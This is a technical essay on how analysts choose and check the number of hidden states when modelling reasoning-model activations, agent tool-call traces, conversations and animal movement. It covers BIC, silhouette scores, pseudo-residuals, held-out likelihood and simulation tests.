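In several controls, Harrasse and colleagues gave both models five states so that the number of states could not affect the comparison. This strengthens their claim that persistence is higher in the reasoning model. With K chosen by BIC, persistence was lower in the reasoning model in 4 of the 16 combinations. In those four, BIC had selected at least three more states for the reasoning model, and a model with more states has more opportunities to switch. With K = 5, the reasoning model had higher persistence in all 12 combinations tested. Each cell below gives the base model's value, then the reasoning model's.

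| Models and benchmark | K chosen by BIC | Persistence at that K | Persistence at K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 3.6 → 6.6 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.74 → 0.82 |
| Qwen-14B, SVAMP | 2.4 → 7.4 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.84 |
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.0 → 5.2 | 0.88 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.76 |
| Qwen-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 2.0 → 7.0 | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.85 |

TVD was also higher in the reasoning model in all 12, so this claim still holds, although the difference is sometimes small (0.60 against 0.62 for Qwen-14B on GSM8K).

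The reasoning models' higher accuracy does not explain their longer stays. On about 1,100 GSM8K problems that both versions of Qwen-14B solved, the probability of staying in a state was 0.71 for the base model and 0.90 for the reasoning model, again with K = 5. For Qwen-1.5B, the values were 0.56 and 0.69. CEBRA's tendency to place neighbouring sentences together does not explain the longer stays either. When Harrasse and colleagues retrained the encoders with randomly chosen, non-adjacent sentences as the close pairs, the difference in persistence kept its direction in all 12 combinations and grew in nine.

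Shuffling the sentences within each trace tests whether their order matters. After shuffling, the switching model predicted worse than a single linear rule in all the settings shown. In the reasoning version of Llama-8B on MATH-500, the average stay in a state fell from 6.8 sentences to 2.1. In the base version it fell only from 3.9 to 3.7, so most of the base model's persistence came from traces dominated by one state rather than from sentence order. This is fairly good evidence that the two models differ in how their activations move over time. It isn't evidence about K, because shuffling leaves the number of sentences unchanged.

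Harrasse and colleagues removed a prior that they describe as encouraging persistence, and the results barely changed. This is a weak control because, according to their formula, the prior adds the same amount to every transition count. That pulls the probabilities towards uniform, so the prior could not have produced long stays in a state.

The state-swap test kept the fitted linear rules but randomly reassigned them to states, and R² fell substantially. EM had fitted each rule to the steps in its own state, so a fall is expected whenever the rules differ. R² would also fall if the five states were straight pieces of one smooth curve. Averaging over random reassignments can also hide a surplus state. Swapping two states at a time would be more informative, because swapping two copies of the same state would not lower R².

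In a more direct test, they used the reasoning model's fitted dynamics to steer the base model while it wrote. On 50 GSM8K problems that the base version of Qwen-1.5B had failed in all eight attempts, the steered model solved 60% within eight attempts. The unsteered baseline is zero because they chose problems the model had already failed, and eight new unsteered attempts at each would probably solve a few. The test also measures whether the dynamics are useful rather than whether the number of states is right, since a model with too many states could steer just as well.

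Two models compared at the same K may still produce traces of different lengths. The average stay is shorter in shorter traces because the end of a trace cuts off the last stay. With a 0.9 probability of staying, stays average 3.6 sentences in a trace of five sentences and 8.5 in a trace of fifty. The probability of staying avoids this problem unless the states mark position in the trace. If five states divided each trace into fifths, the probability of staying would be 0.56 in a trace of 10 sentences and 0.92 in a trace of 50.

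Some evidence suggests that states can mark position in the trace. Gupta and Kumar, in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, fitted switching linear models to 997 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same kind of reasoning model as in the Llama-8B pair. The states followed position and token type, and had almost no relation to labelled phases of reasoning. The studies differ in layer and compression, and Gupta and Kumar found that PCA tends to discard the directions that distinguish phases, so CEBRA may have kept information that PCA lost. Harrasse and colleagues also found that one state in the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B contained 78% of the sentences labelled as managing uncertainty, which is hard to explain by position alone. But their shuffling control can't show whether the states mark position, because it destroys every other kind of order too.

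Other measures can also depend on trace length. *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) avoids choosing K for each model by sorting reasoning steps into 200 clusters by default, for both base and reasoning models. It then counts how often a trace returns to a cluster it has already visited. The reasoning model's traces returned more often, about five times per problem, but a longer trace also has more chances to return.

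### States that split into clones

Persistence is also hard to interpret because splitting a state can lower it. Harrasse and colleagues prove that an analyst can split one state of a switching linear model into several clones, each with the same linear rule and noise, without changing the distribution of the data. The clones divide the original state's incoming transitions in fixed proportions, and each keeps the original probabilities of moving to the other states. When the original model would have stayed in the state, the larger model may move from one clone to another.

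The searching-and-editing agent from earlier has a persistence of $\tfrac{2}{3}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.8) = 0.87$, which is the average of each state's probability of staying, weighted by its share of the steps. Suppose we split "editing" into two equally common clones, A and B. While the agent keeps editing, it may pick A or B at random at each step, or it may always alternate between them.

| | Two states | Clones chosen at random | Clones alternate |
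|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying in "searching" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of staying in an editing state | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Persistence | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Effective number of states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Every possible data set has the same probability under all three models. With three states, the data therefore can't determine whether persistence is 0.87 or 0.60. In general, if the original state takes up a share $\pi_r$ of the steps and stays the same at the next step with probability $a_r$, cloning it lowers persistence by $\pi_r a_r (1-\bar\delta)$. Here $\bar\delta$ is the average probability of remaining in the same clone, given that the original state would have stayed.

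BIC can distinguish the models, although Harrasse and colleagues conclude that no criterion based on the likelihood can. The likelihood alone can't distinguish them, but BIC adds a penalty for each parameter. In eight dimensions, an exact clone adds 112 parameters without improving the fit, so with 37,000 sentences it raises BIC by about 1,180 points, easily enough to reject the clone.

Fitting real activations produces near-copies of a state rather than exact copies. If the noise in one state isn't quite Gaussian, two copies with slightly different noise levels fit a little better than one, and adding the second copy may improve BIC only for the model that wrote more text. That model then has an extra state, and its persistence is lower if the sequence switches between the copies. Harrasse and colleagues see persistence drop sharply as K increases. This is consistent with near-copies appearing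 when K is just above the true number of states, but splitting one real state into two other real states would also lower persistence.

Their theorem on recovering the states from the data assumes that K is known. The same line of work includes *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas and Wang, 2023), which gives conditions under which the data determine a switching model's hidden variables up to a linear transformation and a shift. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that recovering an unknown K requires additional structure. These theorems can support the interpretation of five fitted states if five is the correct number, but they can't show that it is.

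### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Both models should process the same text. An analyst can collect traces from each model, run both models over all of them and record the activations. The number of sentences, the trace lengths and the wording are then identical, so any difference in K comes from the activations. If the models must write their own text, the analyst can take the same number of problems from each and cut windows with equal numbers of consecutive sentences. Ecologists faced the same problem, since the effective number of species in a sample tends to rise with sampling effort, and Chiu and Chao compare communities at a common sample size. To check for position effects, the analyst can follow *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which compares each sentence where a model commits to an action with a position-matched sentence from the same decision.

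2. Both models should share one embedding, trained on equal numbers of sentences from each. Schneider and colleagues trained CEBRA jointly on recordings from several animals, which made the embeddings more consistent without making them worse at decoding behaviour. Sharing can introduce errors of its own. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examines crosscoders, which learn one set of features for a base model and its chat version together. The training penalty can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model even though the base model also has it. It is therefore worth repeating the analysis with each model's own embedding applied to both.

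3. The analyst should fit the same range of K to both models, say one to ten, and report persistence at every K. The improvement in held-out log-likelihood per sentence from each added state is more useful than the selected K. If the two models show the same improvements, they don't differ in the number of states the data support, even if BIC selects different numbers.

4. Intervals should come from resampling problems, keeping both models' traces for each problem together and repeating the embedding and the fit each time. The ± values that Harrasse and colleagues report describe variation between random seeds and benchmarks, so they don't show how much K would change with different problems. It is safer to draw subsets without replacement, because duplicated traces can attract states of their own.

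To measure how much trace length affects the number of states, the analyst can fit the reasoning model's full traces, then fit the same traces cut to the base model's length and number of sentences. If BIC selects five states for the full traces and three for the shortened ones, length alone can explain a two-state gap between the base and reasoning models.

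## Segmenting agent and conversation traces

Activations are already vectors, but an agent's trace is a record of commands, messages and results. Before fitting a model, the analyst has to decide what counts as one observation and how to describe it. These decisions affect K as much as the choice of criterion does.

### Turning steps into observations

Many analysts use fixed rules to label the steps in a trace. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) sorts the steps of coding agents into 13 symbols. These distinguish clean edits from edits that cause syntax errors, and passing test runs from failing ones. *AutoSpec* uses only five symbols.

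A language model can also invent the categories. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable computers. They gave a language model the commands and outputs from 20 runs on each machine. The model proposed categories, combined those that meant the same thing, and gave every step a pair of labels, one for what the agent did and one for what it found out.

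Other studies describe each step with numbers. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses either simple features, such as the type of tool and the error code, or a sentence encoder, a network that turns text into a vector. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use activations from each step of a model's written reasoning. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, use a language model to score users' advice requests on features such as specificity. Ragu and Jonelagadda (2026), in *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking*, estimate how positive and how agitated a speaker is in each utterance. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues keep the least information, recording only whether the model got each task right.

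An HMM over symbols can't have the wrong emission distribution, because a state can have any set of symbol frequencies. But a mixture model can't detect more than one state from individual symbols, because mixing several sets of frequencies gives another set that a single state could have. All the evidence for a second state comes from the order of the steps, so K depends heavily on whether the model describes that order correctly.

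Each state also adds few parameters. Going from five states to six adds 14 parameters with five symbols and 22 with thirteen. On *AutoSpec*'s 114,662 tool calls, a sixth state would improve BIC if it gained just over 0.0007 nats per call with five symbols, or 0.0011 with thirteen. Even a small error in how the model represents the order of calls could produce a gain of that size.

### Which assumptions probably fail

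Simulations by Pohle and colleagues show how each kind of misspecification affects AIC and BIC. So far, claims about which kinds occur in agent traces rest mostly on reasoning, although a few studies have made relevant measurements.

The best evidence concerns differences between agents. *AutoSpec* uses one transition matrix for all eight agents, but the decoded reading phase took up 16% of Opus 5.5's calls and 53% of GLM 5.3's. One agent stayed in the drafting state for about five calls on average and another for more than 400, so no single probability of leaving that state can fit both. If the states were visible and the two agents made equally many calls in that state, sharing one probability would lower the log-likelihood by about 0.07 nats per call. Roughly 1,200 such calls would be enough for BIC to select a second drafting state, even if both agents were doing the same kind of work.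 Differences between tasks probably have a similar effect, but I expect the size of those differences to vary a lot with the benchmark.

The lengths of stay are probably not geometric, though this is inferred, not measured. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) defines a phase of a coding agent's work as the time it holds one hypothesis about the cause of a problem. Within a phase the agent gathers evidence and then edits the code or runs a check, so single-step phases should be rare, whereas an HMM makes one step the most likely length. An analyst could test this by fitting a hidden semi-Markov model, which gives each state its own distribution of stay lengths. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) notes that the ordinary HMM is the special case in which all these distributions are geometric.

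Transition probabilities may also change during a run. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers almost two million tool calls from coding sessions with real users. Agents often read and search just after a request, and edit files or commit changes at the end. The call that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of last calls. This pattern suggests that transition probabilities change but doesn't establish it, because an HMM with fixed transition probabilities can also produce a changing mix of calls if every run starts in a searching state.

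Two studies measured how much each step depends on earlier ones. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tested whether a model that has shown some behaviour in a conversation is more likely to show it again. The previous turn mattered most, but the two turns before it also had an effect. *AutoTool* (2025) examined 6,014 tool calls from 322 runs and found that an agent's recent calls make its next one much easier to predict.

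These results are evidence against a Markov chain fitted directly to the observed labels, but not necessarily against an HMM. In the invented searching-and-editing agent, each latent state depends only on the one before it, but a write follows a read 23% of the time if the step before the read was a write, and 12% if it was another read. The earlier step helps predict the next one because it carries information about the latent state.

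### Clustering by distance

The studies choose the number of states in very different ways.

| Study | Model | Basis for the number | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Unmeasurable* | Clusters linked by a Markov chain | Highest silhouette score | 5 or 6 |
| Yu and colleagues | Clusters linked by a Markov chain | No criterion given | 5 |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | Markov chain built by merging states | Similarity of what happens next | 57 and 41 in two examples |
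| Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues | HMM | Prediction of later tasks | 1 or 3 |
| Baek and colleagues | Gaussian mixture | BIC, with a cap | 6 |
| Ragu and Jonelagadda | HMM with a prior favouring long stays | The prior, with a cap of 8 | 4.5 on average, from text |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* first groups the steps with Ward clustering. This starts with every step in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose union adds least to the squared distances within clusters. Stopping at different points gives different numbers of clusters, and the silhouette score picks one of them. For each step, the score works like this:

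1. Calculate $a$, the average distance from the step to the others in its cluster.
2. Calculate the average distance from the step to the members of each other cluster, and let $b$ be the smallest of these averages.
3. The step's silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is close to 1 if its own cluster is much nearer than any other and negative if another cluster is nearer.

The analyst averages the silhouette score over all steps and keeps the number of clusters with the highest average. Suppose six edits change 0, 1, 4, 5, 20 and 21 lines. Three clusters, one for each pair of neighbours, score 0.81. Two clusters, with the four small edits together, score 0.87. The analyst would choose two, even though the pairs are tight, because wide gaps between clusters raise the score. The score also doesn't take time into account, so it can't separate a read during searching from a read during editing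 if the two have the same features.

After clustering, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* fits a Markov chain by estimating the probability of moving from each cluster to every other cluster, or to success or failure. It tests the chain by comparing the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It also uses AIC to compare the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next cluster depends on the last two. The paper therefore uses AIC to test for memory, not to choose the number of states.

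The memory test can still detect too few clusters. If one cluster contains two kinds of step with different futures, the previous step helps to tell them apart, so the second-order chain predicts better. The test is much worse at detecting too many clusters, because splitting a cluster at random leaves a first-order chain first-order, and the split passes. The test also becomes easier to pass as clusters are added, because with $m$ clusters the second-order chain has about $m(m^2-1)$ extra parameters. To be preferred, it must raise the log-likelihood by about 120 with five clusters and by about 990 with ten.

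In simulations, the two tests together accepted all 30 data sets from a first-order chain and rejected all 15 from a second-order chain; all the rejections came from AIC. On seven other simulated agents, the fitted chain predicted to within 0.053 the share of unseen runs that had succeeded by each step. These simulations barely test the silhouette because the categories were about 18 standard deviations apart. Real steps embedded by a sentence encoder would overlap far more, and the method has not yet been tested on real traces.

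Yu and colleagues also linked clusters with a Markov chain, but they set the number of clusters to five without giving a criterion. They summarised each reasoning step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the activations up to that step. Each new step adds to the matrix in a way that can never lower an eigenvalue, so all 64 values rise or stay level as the reasoning goes on. The clusters therefore probably track position in the reasoning to some extent.

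Yu and colleagues named the clusters by reading the steps in each one, and used each cluster's average position to support the names. That is weak support if position helped form the clusters. The order is also odd in places. In one data set, the cluster named "scenario description" comes fourth of five, after "answer synthesis".

### Merging states with similar futures

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the Alergia algorithm, which compares what happens after each step instead of what the step looks like. It first arranges all the runs in a tree. Each node stands for one exact sequence of steps, such as looking up the user's identity and then checking the user's privileges, and records how many runs reached it and what they did next. The algorithm then merges pairs of nodes that have the same label if their next steps have similar frequencies, both at the nodes themselves and further down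 the tree. The remaining nodes are the states, and their pooled counts give the transition probabilities.

"Similar" usually means that the two frequencies differ by less than

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right),$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of visits to the nodes and the analyst chooses $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, two nodes with ten visits each can differ by up to 0.86. With 1,000 visits each, the limit is 0.09.

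State merging favours states that predict different futures. It can keep two reads apart if one usually leads to more searching and the other to an edit, which the silhouette can't do. It also removes exact clones of a state, because they have the same observable future. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) shows that such clones are possible in ordinary HMMs too. But the limit shrinks towards zero as the data grow, so, much as with BIC, even a tiny difference in futures eventually produces a separate state.

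With little data, the number of states depends largely on the labels. On two of the twelve machines, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues obtained chains with 57 and 41 states. Each chain came from 20 runs of at most 20 turns, so the larger one averaged at most about seven steps per state. With so few steps, Alergia would merge most nodes that share a label. The 57 states therefore probably reflect the number of labels the language model used more than the number of situations the agent was in.

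They reduced both chains to seven states to explain them to readers. For the first, they kept only the shortest paths to success. For the second, they kept the most probable transitions and collapsed groups of states that lead back to one another. Collapsing can obscure important steps, since one group of mostly exploratory states also included reading a file that was important to the attack.

The full chains contain useful information. A small 14-billion-parameter model gained administrator rights in 1 of 60 attempts unaided, and in 23 of 60 when a program tracked the model's position in the chain and suggested each next action. The experiment didn't vary the number of states, so a coarser chain might have worked as well.

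### Predicting later tasks

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues chose K by predictive performance and allowed K = 1, for which the silhouette is undefined. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long sessions of reasoning or coding tasks, fitted HMMs to the first 70% of each session and scored them on the rest. The table shows the difference in each model's total score on the test segment, in nats, relative to K = 1.

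| K | Claude, reasoning | Claude, coding | GPT, reasoning | GPT, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.20 | −1.58 | −0.17 | +0.23 |
| 3 | +0.21 | −1.51 | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| 4 | +0.22 | −1.41 | −0.17 | +0.29 |

A one-state model did best in two of the four sessions. In the other two, the researchers used three states because a fourth added little and slowed the computation, and they caution against reading three as the true number. By the same reasoning, they could have stopped at two states, or even one. A gain of 0.21 nats makes the whole test segment only 1.24 times as probable.

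The three fitted states for Claude's reasoning session look more convincing than this score. Their success rates were 95%, 66% and 16%, and all three tended to persist. The worst would last about 16 tasks on average. A single stretch like that in the test segment would have lowered the one-state model's log-likelihood by nearly 20 nats, so evidently there was none. The test segment was also unrepresentative, because it was the last 30% of the session and all its questions came from the second of two benchmarks run one after the other.

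Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues shuffled the tasks, which should have removed any real dependence between them. With K fixed at three, the uncertainty interval for Claude's reasoning reliability stayed about as wide (0.228, against 0.218 before shuffling). In a simulation with independent outcomes, the three-state model also gave a much wider interval than a model without states. So the wide interval on the real session may come from the extra states, and is not good evidence that failures cluster in time.

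### When better fit stops giving clearer states

None of these studies of tool calls reports BIC or AIC for a range of K, and such results seem to be very rare for agents. The clearest published examples come from studies of conversations.

Baek and colleagues wanted to know whether people phrase requests for advice in a few recurring styles. They reduced 19 features of each request to six factors and fitted Gaussian mixtures to 7,225 requests.

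| Components | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 54,592 | 38,280 | 35,313 | 27,611 | 21,645 | 439 | 494 | −3,589 | −4,865 |
| Silhouette | 0.197 | 0.192 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.140 |

Baek and colleagues tried up to ten components. BIC is lowest at ten and the silhouette score is highest at four, but they reported six because they capped the number of components at the number of factors. There is no general reason for these two numbers to match, since a six-dimensional space can hold any number of groups. Their better argument is that the silhouette score drops after six, which they take to mean that further components only refine existing groups. But they also reject the score's peak at four because the silhouette assumes round clusters of equal spread, and that objection would apply to the drop after six as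 well.

With full covariance matrices, adding the seventh component raised the log-likelihood by about 1.5 nats per request, far more than one would expect from splitting a slightly skewed group. The component may have shrunk onto requests whose scores lie almost on a line or plane, where a Gaussian's density can become extremely high. Plotting the requests assigned to it would help show whether it did.

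An error in an earlier draft shows how fragile the count was. The data accidentally included one feature twice, which produced a seventh factor and a group of requests full of hedging. Both disappeared when Baek and colleagues removed the duplicate. Agreement between clusterings of resampled data also fell, from 0.78 to 0.55, so the version with the duplicate had looked more reliable.

Baek and colleagues don't argue that the six groups are distinct types, and their main finding doesn't depend on it. Models gave a direct answer to 19% of long requests with little specific information, compared with 67% of requests in the baseline group. The average specificity of a request is enough on its own to identify most of these long, unspecific requests without clustering.

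Ragu and Jonelagadda found a similar gap between fit and meaning in 57 acted medical consultations. As they added states to a Gaussian HMM, the likelihood kept rising, but the average stay in a state fell sharply beyond about four states. Beyond eight, the new states mostly covered brief episodes, often of a single utterance. The likelihood was expected to rise because they applied no penalty for extra states. BIC might well have selected a small number of states, because a consultation has only about 67 utterances and a fifth state would have to raise its log-likelihood by about 23 nats.

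They then used a model with a prior that favours staying in the same state. Its average log-likelihood was only slightly lower (44.2 against 45.6), but the average stay rose from 3.0 to 9.7 utterances, and the share of stays lasting one utterance fell from 56% to 6%. The new states also agreed better with phases marked by GPT-5.4 (0.43 against 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, they had defined a phase for GPT-5.4 as a sustained emotional state and told it to ignore minor variations. A model that favours long stays was therefore likely to agree with it better, whether or not the speakers' emotions changed that slowly.

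## Checking what each added state does

A lower BIC shows that an extra state improves the fit by more than its penalty, but not how it does so, which matters more for interpreting the states. The checks below compare models with K and K+1 states fitted to the same data. The first checks need only these two models, so it makes sense to do them before those that require new fits.

### Which state split

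The analyst can start by decoding the data with both models and counting how the labels correspond. Suppose two- and three-state HMMs fitted to 10,000 steps from the searching-and-editing agent give these invented counts:

| Two-state model | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 6,540 | 90 | 37 |
| Editing | 60 | 1,900 | 1,373 |

State A is the old searching state, and B and C split the old editing state. If B contains mostly writes, C contains mostly test runs, and the agent spends several steps at a time in each, the split may well be worth keeping. Other patterns suggest that the new state makes up for something the smaller model left out, as in the simulations by Pohle and colleagues.

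| What the new state looks like | Likely reason for it |
|---|---|
| Its observations differ from its twin's, but the same states follow both | The emission distribution had the wrong shape |
| Its observations match its twin's, and the sequence passes from one to the other | Lengths of stay are not geometric |
| It covers a handful of extreme observations | Outliers |
| It occurs in only some documents, agents or models | Differences between individuals |
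| It takes observations from several old states, and all the boundaries move | Gradual change |

Occupancy is the share of steps spent in a state. It is worth also counting how many documents the state appears in, because a state with 5% of the steps could appear briefly in most documents or come almost entirely from three unusual ones. *Classifying Brazilian Monetary Policy States with Interest Rate Gaps and Markov Models* (de Macedo Santos, 2026) penalised any model in which a state covered less than 8% of the 145 months studied. A fixed limit like this would also remove real but rare states, such as an agent's failure loops, so it is better to read the observations in a rare state before discarding it.

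A state can also have almost no variance. In one set of regressions, de Macedo Santos let each regime have its own variance. The interest rate often stayed the same from month to month, so one regime could fit those months almost exactly, which made the likelihood very large. With three regimes, BIC was −7,924, compared with 220 for the same equation with one shared variance. Activations can cause the same problem, because texts that begin with the same tokens have the same activations at those tokens. If a state's variance is close to the minimum the software allows, the model's BIC means very little.

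Very short stays are another warning sign. If the average stay is barely longer than one step, the state probably picks out individual observations rather than a phase of activity.

### Pseudo-residuals

In an ordinary regression, one can check the model by plotting the differences between observed and predicted values. An HMM's prediction is usually a mixture of several distributions, so a plain difference is hard to read. Pseudo-residuals solve this by converting each observation to a common scale. *An Introduction to Animal Movement Modeling with Hidden Markov Models using Stan* (2018) gives the calculation in two steps:

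$$u_t = \Pr(Y_t \le y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \Phi^{-1}(u_t).$$

Here $u_t$ is the fitted model's probability, given all earlier observations, of a value no larger than the one that occurred. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts this probability into the matching point on a standard normal distribution, so a probability of 97.5% gives a pseudo-residual of 1.96. If the model is right, the pseudo-residuals are independent and follow a standard normal distribution.

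The distribution of the pseudo-residuals shows whether the emission distributions have the right shape. If the model fits, about 14 of 10,000 pseudo-residuals should be above 3 and about 14 below −3. If 150 are above 3, the data have a heavier right tail than the model allows. Pohle and colleagues recommend comparing the residuals of the smaller and larger models. If a third state removes this excess and changes little else, it is probably just fitting the tail, and a more flexible emission distribution might fit the tail with only two states.

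The autocorrelation of the pseudo-residuals shows whether the model describes the order of the observations. With 10,000 pseudo-residuals, nearly all the correlations between values a fixed number of steps apart should be within 0.02 of zero. A correlation of 0.3 between neighbours would mean that the states don't explain why neighbouring observations resemble each other. A peak at a longer lag can reveal a cycle. McClintock and colleagues found a milder problem in a four-state model of an animal's body acceleration, where neighbouring observations were more correlated than the model implied. The model's assumption of the Markov property, geometric stay lengths or conditional independence could have been wrong. The researchers argue that whether to fix such a misfit depends on the aim of the study.

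The formula works for one continuous number at a time. For compressed activations, the analyst can apply it to each coordinate separately, although this misses errors in how the coordinates vary together. For an agent's discrete actions, $u_t$ jumps from one value to the next, so analysts usually draw it at random from within the jump.

Another version conditions on later observations as well as earlier ones. *Hidden Markov Models for Longitudinal Rating Data with Dynamic Response Styles* (2021) recommends this version for judging how well the model fits, and the forecast version above for judging predictions.

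### Held-out documents and runs

Held-out likelihood shows whether an extra state improves prediction on unseen data. The analyst should hold out whole documents or runs, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. With random tokens held out, the training data would contain a near-copy of almost every one of them, and a state that only describes the vocabulary of one long document would seem to improve prediction. For agents, holding out whole tasks is safer, since several runs at the same task may open the same files in the same order.

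It also helps to look at the gain for each held-out document. An average gain of 0.01 nats per token is more convincing if most documents improve than if two documents account for all of it. The variation between documents also gives a standard error that doesn't treat neighbouring tokens as independent.

The study of Brazilian monetary policy shows how held-out data can contradict BIC. With all 145 months, BIC was 110 points lower for four states than for three. De Macedo Santos then fitted both models to the first 116 months and tested them on the last 29. The average loss (negative log-likelihood) was 7.93 nats per month with three states and 8.14 with four. This is weak evidence that three is better, because there was only one test period and the total difference is about 6 nats, but it removes most of the reason for preferring four.

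Passing the held-out likelihood test is less informative than failing it, because when the model is misspecified, a surplus state improves predictions even on new documents. Pohle and colleagues note that cross-validated likelihood is equivalent to AIC in large samples, and that in earlier simulations it was no better than BIC at finding a suitable number of states. Held-out likelihood mainly protects against overfitting and against counting near-copies as independent evidence.

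### Other starting points

Refitting with different random seeds can reveal two problems. If the likelihoods differ a lot, the search needs more starts. If the likelihoods are nearly equal but the decoded states differ, the data don't determine the segmentation, and the analyst shouldn't interpret any one version of it.

*Two dissociable axes of brain hierarchical dynamics track universal and population-specific effects* (2026) used this check to help choose K for brain activity recordings. It fitted models with three to seven states, each from five random starts, and chose five states using both the fit and the Hamming distance, which counts the steps at which two decoded sequences disagree. The final model was the best of 30 further runs. State labels are arbitrary, so the analyst has to match states across runs before counting disagreements.

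Changing the seed repeats the search on the same data. Fitting the model separately to two halves of the documents is a harder test, because a state that depends on a few unusual documents will probably appear in only one half. *AutoSpec*, which chose the largest K that was stable across starts, would have been more convincing with a test like this. Stability still can't show that the states are separate, because a smooth process can produce the same artificial states every time, as a later example shows.

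### Data simulated from the smaller model

The last check is to find out how large an improvement the K+1 model would show if K states were enough. The steps are:

1. Simulate perhaps 100 data sets from the fitted K-state model, with the same number and length of documents as the real data.
2. Pass each one through every later step of the real analysis, including any filtering and the same number of random starts.
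3. Fit K and K+1 states to each simulated data set and record the gain in log-likelihood.
4. Compare these gains with the gain on the real data.

If the real gain is within the simulated range, there is no good evidence for the extra state. If it is much larger, this shows only that the K-state model is wrong in some way, and the new state could still be fitting a heavy tail. This comparison doesn't rely on the large-sample theory behind AIC and BIC, which fails when a model has a spare state.

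The analyst can find out what is wrong by comparing other features of the simulated and real data. *hmmTMB* (2022), which describes an R package for HMMs, recommends calculating a chosen statistic for each simulated data set and checking whether the real value is far in the tail of the simulated values. For a coding agent, the statistic could be the length of unbroken runs of writes, or how often the agent makes another edit immediately after a failed test. If the four-state model reproduces the features that matter for the study and the fifth state only improves others, four states may be enough.

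### The muskox example in six steps

Pohle and colleagues combine most of these checks in a six-step procedure and demonstrate it on the movements of one female muskox in east Greenland. A GPS collar recorded the animal's position every hour for nearly three years, giving 25,103 positions, about 1% of them missing. They used these positions to calculate the distance moved in each hour and the change in direction.

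The first step, before fitting any models, is to decide which numbers of states are plausible. Biologists expected resting, feeding and moving, and thought three or four states would be reasonable. Pohle and colleagues chose a range of two to five and fitted each model from 50 random starts. They argue that including implausible models makes it more likely that one of them will be selected by chance.

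The second step is to inspect each model, starting with the smallest. In the two-state model, one state had short movements with many reversals and the other had long, directed movements. With three states, they looked like resting (almost no movement), feeding (about 59 metres an hour with many turns) and travelling (about 286 metres an hour with few turns). The four-state model also split the more active behaviour into moving and long-distance travel. Long-distance travel made up only about 6% of the time, and the biologists doubted that muskoxen in this area often flee or get displaced. In the five-state model, two states averaged 3.4 and 10.8 metres an hour. The collar's error was about 10 metres, so these two states may differ only in GPS accuracy.

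In the third step, the pseudo-residuals for distance showed that the two-state model fitted both tails badly. Models with three or more states gave a reasonable distribution. But the autocorrelation had a daily cycle in every model, because none of them included the time of day. The cycle was weaker with five states than with two, so some of the added states were probably making up for the missing daily rhythm.

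Pohle and colleagues consult the criteria only in the fourth step. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their AIC values and parameter counts.

| States | Parameters | AIC | BIC | ICL | Gain in log L from the last state added | Gain per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 350,199 | 350,297 | 354,829 | | |
| 3 | 21 | 345,285 | 345,456 | 351,545 | 2,466 | 0.098 |
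| 4 | 32 | 343,405 | 343,665 | **350,160** | 951 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 45 | **342,782** | **343,147** | 351,248 | 324 | 0.013 |

Within this range AIC and BIC are lowest at five states, and both kept falling up to the nine-state model mentioned earlier. BIC is 517 points lower for five states than for four, even though the fifth state raises the log-likelihood by only 0.013 nats per position, which makes a typical observation about 1.3% more probable. A gain of just 0.0026 nats per position would have been enough to lower BIC. With the same gain per position in a recording of fewer than about 4,200 positions, or just under six months of data, BIC would have been lower for four states than for five.

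ICL is lowest at four states. Adding the fourth state raises the log-likelihood by 951 and lowers the log-probability of the decoded sequence by about 200. Adding the fifth raises the log-likelihood by only 324 and lowers the log-probability of the decoded sequence by about 800, because it is often unclear which of two similar states the animal is in.

A test based on simulating from the four-state model would almost certainly have rejected four states. If four states were right, standard theory suggests that a fifth would raise the log-likelihood by about 6.5, and even several times that is far below the observed gain of 324. Similar tests would probably have rejected five, six, seven and eight states as well, so this method would not have shown how many states to report.

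The fifth step is to choose the number of states using all this information and the aim of the study, and the sixth is to report every model that remains reasonable. Pohle and colleagues accept either three or four states. To explain when the muskox switches behaviour, they would instead add time of day to the model and start again. *Flexible estimation of the state dwell-time distribution in hidden semi-Markov models* (2021) later fitted a three-state model with flexible lengths of stay to muskox movement data, and the model's pseudo-residuals looked reasonable.

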